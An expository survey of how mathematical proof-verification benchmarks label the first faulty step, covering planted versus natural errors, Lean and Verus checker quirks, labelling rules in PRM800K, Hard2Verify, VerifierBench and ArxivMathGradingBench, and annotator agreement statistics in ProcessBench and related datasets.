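In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind, starting from 17,825 mathematical statements in words, each paired with a correct Lean translation. Claude Sonnet 4 then altered the translations to introduce errors from a list of 28 types. Some types are specific to Lean, such as errors involving subtraction on natural numbers, where 3 − 5 equals 0. For each altered statement, the model recorded the type of error, the faulty piece of code and a correction.

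This filter kept an altered statement only if Lean could compile it, the opposite of the filter in FormalRewardBench. Compiling shows that a statement is well formed, but it can't confirm that the translation is wrong.

A language model therefore had to check the labels. Claude Sonnet 4, which had also planted the errors, was given a different prompt to compare each altered statement with the original and classify the error again. Of the 56,673 statements that compiled, 52,521 (about 93%) passed. If the model gets a concept wrong, it could plant a harmless change and then confirm it as an error. A manual check of 200 items found 98% of the labels correct, which is reassuring, although 200 is a small part of the collection.

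Wang and colleagues trained a verifier, FormalRx-8B, on most of this material and tested it on the rest. It identified the faulty code correctly in 75.0% of cases, compared with 73.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without that training. They also tested whether verifiers could tell good translations from bad ones in ConsistencyCheck, where the errors occurred naturally. On the F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, FormalRx-8B and GPT-5-mini were almost level on the planted errors (0.881 and 0.877), but GPT-5-mini scored much higher on the natural ones (0.740 compared with 0.596). The two collections contain different proportions of faulty translations, which also affects F1, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

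Faulty translations can also affect the proofs that a benchmark labels correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems, including miniF2F. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks solvers to prove an inequality and find when equality holds, but several Lean versions include only the inequality. Lean would accept a proof of the inequality alone, which is an incomplete solution to the original problem.

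Even the checker's approval is occasionally wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof appear to succeed although Lean's core had never checked it. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug, including one for a miniF2F problem. FormalRewardBench takes its correct proofs from the same family of models, and it is unknown whether any of those proofs depends on the bug.

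### What a rejection leaves open

When Lean rejects a proof, the text is not a valid proof of that statement in that version of Lean, but the idea behind it may still be sound. In the example with the swapped assumptions, the prose equivalent would be "since *b* < *c* and *a* < *b*, we have *a* < *c*", which is valid. Another FormalRewardBench sample concerns the theorem *n*·0 = 0. Its comments describe a correct argument, which is to swap the factors and then use the fact that 0·*n* = 0. Lean rejects the proof because the code cites the fact that *n*·0 = 0 instead.

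The prompt for minimal variations also suggests changing the name of a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically. For example, `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, could become `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Lean would then reject a step such as (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², although the identity is still true and a reader who saw only the mathematics would find no error to mark.

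The line where a checker stops may also differ from the line that someone edited, which can expose a wrong label. For example, if an edit weakens step 2 of the four-step proof to "a multiple of 4", the benchmark may label step 2 as the error. Lean can accept the weakened step and will stop at step 4, as a careful reader would.

In other cases, the checker rejects a true statement, so labeling the rejected line as the error would be wrong. Yang and colleagues show a program that finds the largest number in a list. One of its invariants is that the current maximum appears in the part already read. Verus reported that this invariant failed. According to the language model that diagnosed the failure, the invariant was correct, but the others were too weak to exclude states that the program never reaches, such as a maximum of 0 in a list containing only −1.

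A proof checker can reject a proof for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument, such as a syntax error or a library fact cited under a name that no longer exists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that Lean and its library change so quickly that a benchmark can stop compiling within months. Changes in Verus have similar effects. Yang and colleagues ran an older repair system on the same benchmark with two versions of Verus, and its success rate fell from 75.3% with the older version to 52.7% with the newer one. The drop occurred partly because the system's prompts suited the older error messages, and partly because the newer version rejects some proofs that the older one accepted.

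For minimal variations, running the original and the altered proof in the same version removes this problem. If the original passes, an outdated name elsewhere in the proof can't be why the altered version fails. The forced mistakes and verbose proofs have no original to compare against, because Claude wrote them from the theorem alone, so the filter on error messages has to remove any that fail for superficial reasons.

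#### Gaps in prose

Version C of the worked example includes the claim that the product is a multiple of 8, but no reason for it. Lean has no direct equivalent of this step, because every claim in a formal proof needs something to justify it. The translator has to choose what to put in its place, and that choice determines the verdict. If the translator uses a placeholder, Lean warns that the proof is incomplete, whether the missing reason is trivial or central to the argument. If the translator uses a tactic that tries all eight possible remainders of the first integer on division by 8, Lean accepts the step, but the argument it checks is not in the original proof. If the tactic is too weak, Lean rejects a true claim. None of these outcomes shows whether the author was entitled to leave the reason out, which is what a human grader would judge.

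The same choice can hide a real error. Step 4 of Version B concludes that the product is a multiple of 24 because it is a multiple of 4 and of 6. A faithful translation would need a rule for combining divisors, and Lean would reject the step because 4 and 6 share the factor 2. But steps 2 and 3 already show that the product is a multiple of 8 and of 3. If the translator lets a tactic use every earlier result, the tactic can derive divisibility by 24 from those two facts instead of from the faulty reason. Lean then accepts the translation, although the label "error at step 4" is correct for the prose.

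## How is the first error marked in proofs that nobody altered?

When nobody has altered a proof, there is no original to compare it with, so people must read it and decide where it fails. Readers who understand the proof equally well can still choose different steps. They may disagree about whether a missing reason counts as an error, or about whether to mark the step where a mistake begins or the later step where it makes the argument fail. Benchmark makers settle these questions with written labelling rules, which differ enough that the same proof can have a first error under one benchmark's rules and none under another's.

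### PRM800K

Much of this work starts from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's correct solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected its labels to train a process reward model, not to test verifiers. They wanted to know whether a model learns more from judgments of single steps than from the correctness of final answers. Their best model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers a program can check. That was a leading result in 2023 but is now only of historical interest.

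A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions, and labellers judged them one step at a time. The labelling instructions define three labels.

- A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computations in it are easy to verify.
- A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is negative.

Under these definitions, a true step can be marked negative. Suppose a solution replaced the four-step proof with "Checking all 24 possible remainders shows that 24 divides the product". The claim is true, but a labeller could mark it negative because nobody can verify 24 computations at a glance.

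In the main text of the paper, the neutral label is instead for ambiguous steps, so that users of the data can decide later whether to count them as right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting them as right. If a solution has a neutral step before its first negative one, that choice determines which step counts as its first error.

In the first phase of labelling, the model proposed several alternatives for each next step, labellers judged all of them, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every alternative was negative, the labeller could write a step instead. This was slow because many alternatives repeated each other and some solutions contained long runs of neutral steps. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first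 negative step.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to allow a fair comparison between training on final answers and training on step labels. For a flawed solution, a wrong final answer shows only that a mistake exists, while step labels also show where it is. Labels on later steps would have widened that advantage. The researchers also wanted both kinds of labelling to take similar effort, since anyone judging a solution without an answer key already has to find its first mistake. Neither reason implies that later steps are unimportant. In version A of the worked example, where step 2 claims a factor of 16, step 1 would be positive, step 2 negative, and steps 3 and 4 would have no label.

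The second phase also influenced which mistakes entered the collection. In each of ten rounds, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the solutions with wrong final answers that their current PRM scored highest, then retrained the PRM on the new labels. This directed the labellers' time to mistakes that the PRM had missed. But it also made solutions like version A rare, because version A reaches a true conclusion through a false step. The share of solutions with correct final answers fell from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second.

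#### Quality control

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one method. Before the second phase, each labelled 30 screening questions. The researchers had marked the steps in these that someone could reasonably call incorrect, and they admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also mixed 10 to 20 such questions into every later round, removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality, and prepared teaching material on common mistakes. The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels. About 800,000 remain without the quality-control labels and those from tasks that labellers couldn't complete.

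A labeller who disagreed with the researchers a quarter of the time could therefore pass the screening. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the labels since, so their error rate is unknown. Label errors matter more in testing than in training, because training uses hundreds of thousands of labels and can still work if some are wrong.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues designed Hard2Verify as a test from the start and used much harder problems. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for one solution to each. They discarded unsuitable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 responses with 1,860 steps in total. 78.5% of these responses are to open-ended problems, so a verifier can't judge them by comparing the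 final answer with a memorized one.

Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each response, and three rounds of review followed. Annotators had the official solution and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. On average, a response took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. Together these times account for the reported total of over 500 hours, so the 63 minutes probably cover all three reviews. Each review would then have taken about 20 minutes, so the reviewers more likely checked the first annotator's judgments than worked through the whole proof again.

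The annotators accepted a step only if its calculations were right and its conclusions followed from earlier correct steps. When a step used a theorem, they had to check that the theorem's assumptions held and that the solution applied its conclusion properly. They also rejected any step that carried forward an earlier error.

Under this rule, 780 of the 1,860 steps are incorrect. The verifier scores that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 158 of the 200 responses contain at least one incorrect step, so a flawed response has about five on average. The labels don't distinguish steps that make a new mistake from steps that inherit an earlier one. Solutions usually start well and go wrong after a few steps.

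A missing case is harder to locate because the error is something the proof leaves out. If the overall proof misses a case, the annotators mark its last step as incorrect. If the argument for an intermediate result misses a case, they mark the step that states that result. In the instructions' example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately but covers only whole numbers in the positive case. The error belongs to the step that concludes the positive case. The example also leaves out zero, apparently by accident, so the last step of the proof is wrong too.

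This convention can put the first error at the end of a proof, long after the incomplete list of cases appears. A verifier that names the step with the incomplete list has found the flaw but gets no credit. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators about the convention but did not include it in the prompts they gave to verifiers.

The prompts also omit the requirement that claims have enough support. They define an incorrect step as one that contains a mathematical error, is inconsistent with what came before, or relies on an earlier error. This may partly explain why Pandit and colleagues found that one verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, kept accepting claims with too little justification. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 considered only one of the possible cases for a number. The annotators rejected the step, but the verifier accepted it. A missing case is a flaw that a good verifier should notice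 without special instructions. But the annotators also objected that the solution used a known theorem without specifying an estimate, and the prompt did not include that requirement.

### VerifierBench

In VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that contains the 888 model-written proofs, annotators with PhD-level training record the first fatal error separately from any recoverable errors before it.

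Kong and colleagues count some errors as fatal, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence or treating a necessary condition as sufficient. Recoverable errors, like notation slips and small algebraic mistakes, need only a minor correction. Annotators write a comment explaining what fails and why, and they refer doubtful cases for discussion. They don't have to record errors after the first fatal one, because the proof has already failed.

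One published item contains a model's proof that, among smooth closed curves that enclose a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9. Step 5 defines a vector that points to the right of the curve but then uses a curvature formula for a vector that points to the left, which gives the curvature the wrong sign. The slip is harmless because the argument depends only on the curvature being constant, which is true with either sign.

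The serious mistake is in step 9. By then, the proof has shown that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest, but the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would fail for the function *x*³. Its slope is zero only at *x* = 0, so a lowest point could only be there, but the function has no lowest point.

The experts recorded a recoverable error at step 5 and the first fatal error at step 9. Hard2Verify's annotators would have to mark step 5 as the first error, and PRM800K's labellers would probably have stopped there too. A verifier that ignored the sign error at step 5 but explained exactly why the proof fails would get no credit for the location under either rule.

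Whether an error is fatal or recoverable depends on how someone would repair the proof. In version A, the error at step 2 is recoverable because changing two numbers fixes it. Step 4 of version B is harder to classify. It fits one of Kong and colleagues' examples of a fatal error, an unjustified implication that is essential to the argument, but it also fits the definition of a recoverable error, because replacing "4 and of 6" with "8 and of 3" repairs it. Version C leaves out the reason for the factor of 8, a small omitted justification of the kind that Kong and colleagues list as recoverable.

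The distinction affects the verdict less than the location. Kong and colleagues write that recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof, but under their scoring instructions, a proof is correct only if it has no errors of either kind. A verifier that accepted version A as sound apart from a wrong number would therefore get the verdict wrong.

Kong and colleagues' annotators saw language models' reports on each proof, including a prediction of the first faulty step, which could affect the labels. They were told not to trust these reports and to decide for themselves, but someone who has just read that step 5 is wrong may examine it more closely than the other steps. Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, withheld even the reference solution from their annotators.

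Kong and colleagues also used a language model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, to help choose the proofs. The model judged each proof several times, and they kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. This makes the benchmark harder by removing errors that the model catches every time. It probably also removes errors that the model misses every time, which may be the ones verifiers most need to learn to find.

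### Errors that authors reported themselves

Labels for ArxivMathGradingBench come from mathematicians who reported mistakes in their own papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* introduced this set of 100 research papers with 109 errors. When authors upload a new version of a paper to the preprint server arXiv, they can add a comment about what they changed. The researchers searched papers posted from 2023 to 2025 for comments with typical wording about fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, then filtered the results with the language model GPT-5.4 nano. They checked the remaining candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with a specific error location.

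The location is the name of a result, such as "Lemma 4.1". The proof of a lemma in a research paper can run for pages, so this label is much less precise than a step number. It also doesn't describe the mistake, so a verifier that flags Lemma 4.1 for an invented reason gets the same credit as one that finds the real problem.

The comments describe mistakes of very different severity. One author reports minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1, another reports a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1 that left the main results unchanged, and a third writes that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect and that nobody knows whether the main result is true. The labels have the same form in all three cases, so a score on this benchmark combines minor mistakes with errors that Kong and colleagues would call fatal.

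The label may not identify the first error either. In the paper with two corrections, Theorem 1.5 may have needed a change only because its proof uses Lemma 2.1. The theorem's error would then be carried forward from the lemma, but this isn't clear from the comment, and the benchmark lists both locations.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, to test a plain prompt and their own method, which rewrites a proof into small self-contained parts before checking it. Both missed roughly 40% of the errors, even when the reports from eight runs were combined. The test was lenient in some ways, since a verifier had to name only the right lemma and could name several others. Each verifier also reported several locations per paper that matched no label. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the number of unmatched locations is an upper limit on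 the false alarms. The set also can't measure how well verifiers find errors that nobody has found yet.

### Three choices that determine the label

The table applies the four benchmarks' rules to the altered versions of the worked example. Where a cell has two answers, the instructions support both.

| Benchmark | Version A: false factor of 16 in step 2 | Version B: invalid inference in step 4 | Version C: missing reason in step 2 |
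|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Step 2, with no labels after it | Step 4 | No error |
| Hard2Verify | Steps 2 and 4 | Step 4 | No error, or steps 2 and 4 |
| VerifierBench | Recoverable error at step 2 | Fatal or recoverable error at step 4 | Recoverable error at step 2, or no error |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | The whole result, if its author reports the mistake | The whole result, if its author reports the mistake | The whole result, if its author reports the gap |

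#### Dividing the text into steps

A label can't be more precise than the steps it refers to. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write each step on a new line, so a step is often a single equation. In their published example, "So 5x = 2(3x-7)" and "So 5x = 6x - 14" are separate steps. In Hard2Verify and VerifierBench, the model that wrote each proof also divided it into steps. Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions have only 9.3 steps on average. Step 5 of the proof about curves contains a differentiation, a definition and the use of a formula, and the label "step 5" doesn't show which of them contains the error.

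Longer steps make the location easier to guess and less informative. If the worked example had a single step, every verifier that rejected version A would also locate its error. Steps can also be too short. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of cutting solutions at blank lines, because it splits up connected reasoning and creates many steps in long solutions. They removed the line breaks and had a language model divide the text again into steps that each held one unit of reasoning. These steps are easier to label, but dividing a proof differently can change the number of its first faulty step even if the wording stays the same, so verifiers and annotators have to use the same division.

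#### Deciding whether a gap is an error

PRM800K's rule for gaps depends on how easily a reader can check the claim. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trained PRMs for several subjects, has a similar rule with the labels GOOD, OK and BAD. Even a true step is BAD if checking it takes extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or an obscure reference. Version C passes under both rules because most readers can quickly see why the product is a multiple of 8. A less experienced reader might not see this, and could reasonably label the step differently.

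Pandit and colleagues require that each conclusion follow from earlier correct steps, but not that the solution spell out every detail. If a solution says only that a second case is similar to the first, annotators have to check whether the first argument applies to the second case. If it does, the step can pass. By that standard, version C is acceptable, since the factor of 8 follows from what the reader knows about four consecutive integers. The same instructions also list an "unfounded logical leap" as an error, and an annotator who applied that phrase strictly would reject step 2. Step 4 would then fail too, because it uses the factor of 8.

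Kong and colleagues give more weight to how important the missing part is. They treat a small omission as recoverable, but an unsupported implication that the argument needs can be fatal. This is closer to how referees treat research papers, where the missing part may be the main difficulty. In the smaller set of refereed AI proofs that accompanies ArxivMathGradingBench, one labelled error is a claim that certain relations turn into the reversed relations. The referees objected that the proof gave no calculation or argument for this claim, and they didn't need to show that it was false.

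#### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Some rules label the rest of a solution without anyone reading it. *AutoPRM* (2024) followed one that it credits to Uesato and colleagues (2022). Annotators looked for the first significant error, meaning a step that has incorrect reasoning or that must be revised before the correct solution can be reached. Every step before it counted as correct and every step after it as incorrect. In version A, this mislabels step 3, which is true and doesn't use step 2. The first error is still at step 2, so the mislabeling matters only when a verifier has to judge every step.

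The automatic rule does more damage when a solution corrects itself. Recent models often write long solutions in which they notice a mistake and go back. Suppose version A continued with the remark that 16 does not divide 1·2·3·4, and then proved the factor of 8 properly. *AutoPRM*'s rule would label the correction as an error. The instructions in *VersaPRM* allow a GOOD step to correct an earlier mistake. Yang, He and colleagues likewise accept a later step if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors, and reject it if it builds on the mistake. They had a language model apply these rules to label 1.7 million training samples.

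A corrected mistake also raises the question of whether the whole solution is flawed. Yang, He and colleagues gave three existing PRMs two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the solutions later corrected. They counted both sets as correct. All three PRMs were less accurate on the second set, with accuracy falling from 98% to 88% for the best and from 79% to 27% for the worst. The researchers attribute the drop to training data that stops at the first error and therefore contains no corrections. But every solution in the second set contains a wrong step, so a verifier would be right to reject them under Hard2Verify's rule that one incorrect step makes the whole response incorrect.

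## How well do annotators agree on which step fails first?

Annotators who follow the same written rules still choose different steps. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts independently mark the first error in model-written solutions. All three chose the same step in 66.7% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 47.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Labels are therefore less certain for hard proofs than for word problems, and a verifier that disagrees with a label may have chosen a step that some of the experts also chose.

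### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. For error locations, the labels are the step numbers plus "no error". If two annotators choose the same label for 70 of 100 solutions, their raw agreement is 0.70.

Two people who guessed would also match now and then. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that it could have been:

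kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A four-step proof has five possible labels, so two people picking at random would agree one time in five, a chance agreement of 0.20. If observed agreement is 0.70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Annotators who guess are less likely to agree on longer solutions because they have more steps to choose from. The table shows, for three cases, what raw agreement of 0.70 becomes after correcting for chance, assuming that guessers are equally likely to choose each label.

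| Available labels | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" or "flawed" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Four steps or "no error" | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| Ten steps or "no error" | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label, because annotators use some labels more than others. Suppose both annotators accept half the solutions and spread their other labels evenly over four steps. By chance, they would both choose "no error" a quarter of the time and the same step a sixteenth of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.31, and raw agreement of 0.70 gives a kappa of 0.56. Chance agreement rises further when errors cluster at certain steps, as in ProcessBench, where a large proportion of first errors occur in the early steps.

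Unweighted kappa also treats every mismatch alike. Annotators who choose steps 4 and 5 count as disagreeing as much as annotators who choose steps 4 and 12, although the first pair may have found the same mistake and disagreed only about where it begins. A weighted kappa, like the one Ospanov and colleagues used for olympiad grades, counts nearby choices as partial agreement. This helps in such cases, but it can also give partial credit to annotators who found unrelated mistakes in neighbouring steps.

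Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the four-step example that is 1 − 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.625 again, though the two coefficients can differ slightly because they estimate chance differently. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some items. Fleiss' kappa also handles more than two annotators, but it needs the same number of labels for every item.

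### How ProcessBench got its labels

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four collections. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain competition problems of increasing difficulty. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the errors arose naturally.

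The models had divided their solutions very unevenly. Some put a blank line after almost every equation, while others put several inferences in one long paragraph. Zheng and colleagues used the same approach as Yang, He and colleagues, removing the line breaks and having a language model, here Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide the text again without changing it. The model still altered the wording in less than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed. Every annotator of a solution therefore saw the same steps, and steps were similar in size across solutions.

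The final sample has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, with 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from the other three collections.

Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They reported hesitating over olympiad problems when they weren't sure how to approach them, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check the model's solution step by step. Lightman and colleagues had withheld reference solutions. Whether to provide them depends partly on the difficulty of the problems, since an annotator who can't solve a problem may be unable to judge an unfamiliar approach without help.

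The instructions list mathematical, logical, conceptual and "completeness" errors, the last of which include missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. Beyond this list, Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise. Two experts could therefore apply different standards to the same gap and both follow the instructions.

Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. The table covers the remaining solutions.

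| Collection | Flawed solutions | Average steps in these | First three agreed | Fourth annotator needed | Fifth annotator needed | First three agreed on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 5.3 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 6.8 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 8.9 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 8.6 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

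Annotators agree more often on correct solutions partly because they can accept a solution in only one way but can reject it at any of several steps. Even when they could see that the final answer was wrong, and so knew that the solution had an error, they could still choose different steps. The number of steps can't explain the whole decline in agreement from one collection to the next. Flawed solutions in Omni-MATH are slightly shorter than those in OlympiadBench, yet the annotators agreed on them less often.

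Three annotators agree less often than two do, so these percentages look worse than they would in a study with pairs of annotators. When a fourth label settled which step failed first, exactly two of the first three annotators had agreed, so one of the three pairs matched. When a fifth was needed, at most one pair matched. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, between 56% and 65% of the pairs among the first three annotators therefore named the same step.

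About 476 of the 2,221 flawed solutions (21%) needed a fifth annotator, which means that two of the five experts rejected the published label. That label is still the best available guess, but a verifier that gives the minority's answer agrees with two people who have doctoral-level training.

### The solutions without a majority

All of these percentages exclude the discarded solutions, on which the first three annotators always disagreed. Across ProcessBench, these annotators agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% of all the solutions they labelled, including the 30% that were discarded.

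The first three experts agreed on 54% of the flawed solutions that remained after others were discarded. The rate for all flawed solutions must be lower, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because the discarded solutions have no agreed label and some may not be flawed. If all the discarded solutions were flawed, the first three experts agreed on about a third of all flawed solutions.

With five experts, the voting rule discards a solution only if they give at least three different answers. Suppose they read version C of the worked example, which leaves out the reason for the factor of 8, and some accept it while the rest mark step 2. One of these two answers must get at least three votes, so the solution stays in the benchmark even if two experts reject its label. A solution would be discarded if, for example, two experts accepted it, two chose step 3, and one chose step 6.

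For nearly a third of the solutions, then, the experts could not narrow the first failing step down to two candidates. Such a solution might contain several flaws of debatable seriousness, or one confused idea that affects several steps. It might also be so badly written that readers reconstruct different arguments from it.

Discarding these solutions is defensible because a benchmark needs an answer key, but it means that ProcessBench favours errors that are easy to agree on. Real model output also contains errors that annotators dispute, and a ProcessBench score is not evidence of how a verifier will handle those. A benchmark maker could keep the disputed solutions in a separate set with all five labels and check whether a verifier at least chooses a step that some expert chose.

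### Higher figures from easier problems

Studies from 2023 and 2024 often reported much higher agreement. They are now mainly of historical interest because they used weaker models and simpler problems, but they help explain why annotators agree.

In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) had two annotators mark the first major mistake in 100 solutions to GSM8K problems. As in *AutoPRM*, a step counted as a mistake if it was wrong or if a solver would have to undo it. The annotators could see a reference solution. They agreed with a kappa of 0.93, which the researchers considered high enough to let one annotator label the full set of 400 solutions alone.

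That figure may rest on very few mistakes. All 400 solutions had correct final answers, and the annotator found a major mistake in only 5% of those produced by the researchers' new method and 9% of those produced by the standard one. If the first 100 were similar, about seven contained a major mistake. The annotators would then have agreed mostly that solutions had no major mistake, and a single disagreement among the 100 would have given a kappa of about 0.92.

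*Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection in which flawed solutions were much more common. The researchers recruited teachers to mark the first error in 1,002 solutions, again to GSM8K problems and with access to a reference solution. To get flawed solutions, they had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 50 times and kept its most common wrong solution. They added rephrased correct solutions for balance. A second annotator labelled a tenth of the collection, and kappa was 0.75. If chance agreement was 0.31, as in the earlier calculation, the annotators chose the same label for about 83% of the solutions they both labelled.

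*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest agreement, on BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of solutions by the model PaLM 2. People labelled 300 solutions to each of four tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multistep arithmetic. At least three annotators read each solution, and alpha ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The annotators had no expertise in the subject, and the tasks didn't require any. In one example, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step. Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, so the near-perfect agreement is unsurprising.

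Some benchmarks have no agreement figure even though two people labelled every item. For *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two annotators label each of 2,999 solutions and sent every disagreement to a supervisor. Half of the labelled solutions went through a second check, and the researchers inspected about a tenth themselves. These checks probably improved the final labels, but the paper reports no agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell how many disagreements the supervisors settled.

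Annotators agree closely on the first error in easy arithmetic for several reasons. A step often contains a single calculation, so there is little doubt about which step a wrong number belongs to. Anyone can check that 11 × 11 = 133 is wrong without choosing a standard of rigour. The solutions are short, and a reference solution usually follows nearly the same route, so an annotator can compare the two until the numbers differ. A step in a proof, however, may contain a definition, an inference and an appeal to a theorem. It may also be true but insufficiently justified, and an annotator can't settle that by comparing it with a reference solution that takes a different approach.

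More recent evidence suggests that difficulty lowers agreement even when the annotators and rules stay the same. In *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), science and engineering graduates judged whether model-written problems and answers were correct, with two annotators judging each item independently. Some items were derived from GSM8K and others from MATH. Fleiss' kappa for answers was 0.87 on the easier items and 0.76 on the harder ones. For problems, it fell from 0.88 to 0.72.

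These values measure agreement on verdicts, so agreement on locations could be lower. They also cover only the answers in the finished benchmark, which excludes answers with more than one typical type of error. Like the ProcessBench percentages, they probably overstate agreement on unfiltered material. Liang and colleagues attribute their lowest values to real ambiguity between categories, and had experts settle the remaining disputes.

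### Disagreement about proofs

Few published figures show how often annotators agree on the first error in a complete proof. Hard2Verify's rounds of review can correct mistakes, but they don't measure how often two people would independently choose the same step. The closest recent figure for olympiad proofs is for agreement on grades rather than error locations. Trojan-Bench's two annotators gave the same grade to 58% of its human-made solutions.

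Mathematicians disagree even about whether a short proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The respondents disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

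The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised against it. Most didn't change their minds. They probably understood the objection but didn't think it made the proof invalid, since it should have persuaded anyone who had just overlooked the flaw. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

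One proof can't show how common such disputes are, and the researchers asked for a verdict on the proof rather than the step where it first fails. Still, the result matters for benchmarks because it separates disagreements caused by oversight from those caused by different standards. An annotator who overlooked a false calculation will usually accept the correction once a colleague or supervisor points it out. Annotators with different standards may still disagree after an hour of discussion, and adding more annotators would only show which standard is more common in the group.

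Experts in other fields disagree similarly when they judge arguments sentence by sentence. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of correct and flawed solutions, one of which has 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Two doctors independently marked sentences in the surgery arguments as untrue, illogical, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed. They agreed on 80% of the 2,383 sentences. That figure is high mainly because both accepted more than half of them. Both marked only 56% of the 1,077 sentences that at least one of them marked.

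When most steps in a benchmark's proofs are correct, annotators who label every step as right or wrong will agree on many routine steps. Their overall agreement can therefore be high even if they often disagree about which step fails first. Reporting agreement on the first error separately avoids this problem.

### Checking annotators against known errors

Annotators who agree can all be wrong, since they may overlook the same unstated assumption or follow the same misleading hint in a reference solution. ProcessBench includes one check for this. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, unless the reference answer is wrong, so Zheng and colleagues discarded any such solution that the annotators had agreed to accept. These made up less than 1% and came mostly from the two olympiad-level collections.

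This is reassuring, but the annotators had the reference answers, so they knew to keep looking for an error when a solution's final answer was wrong. They had no such warning for solutions like version B of the worked example, where they were most likely to miss an error.

Another part of FindTheFlaws suggests that background information can influence annotators. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians evaluate a model's answers to medical questions chosen because the model often got them wrong. Partway through, they told the clinicians that the model's accuracy on these questions was 20%. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model on 57.6% of the remaining questions, down from 69.1%. The rate for the other clinicians hardly changed. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. The result is still a reason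 for caution, because annotators who receive the same hint may agree with each other more often without becoming more accurate.

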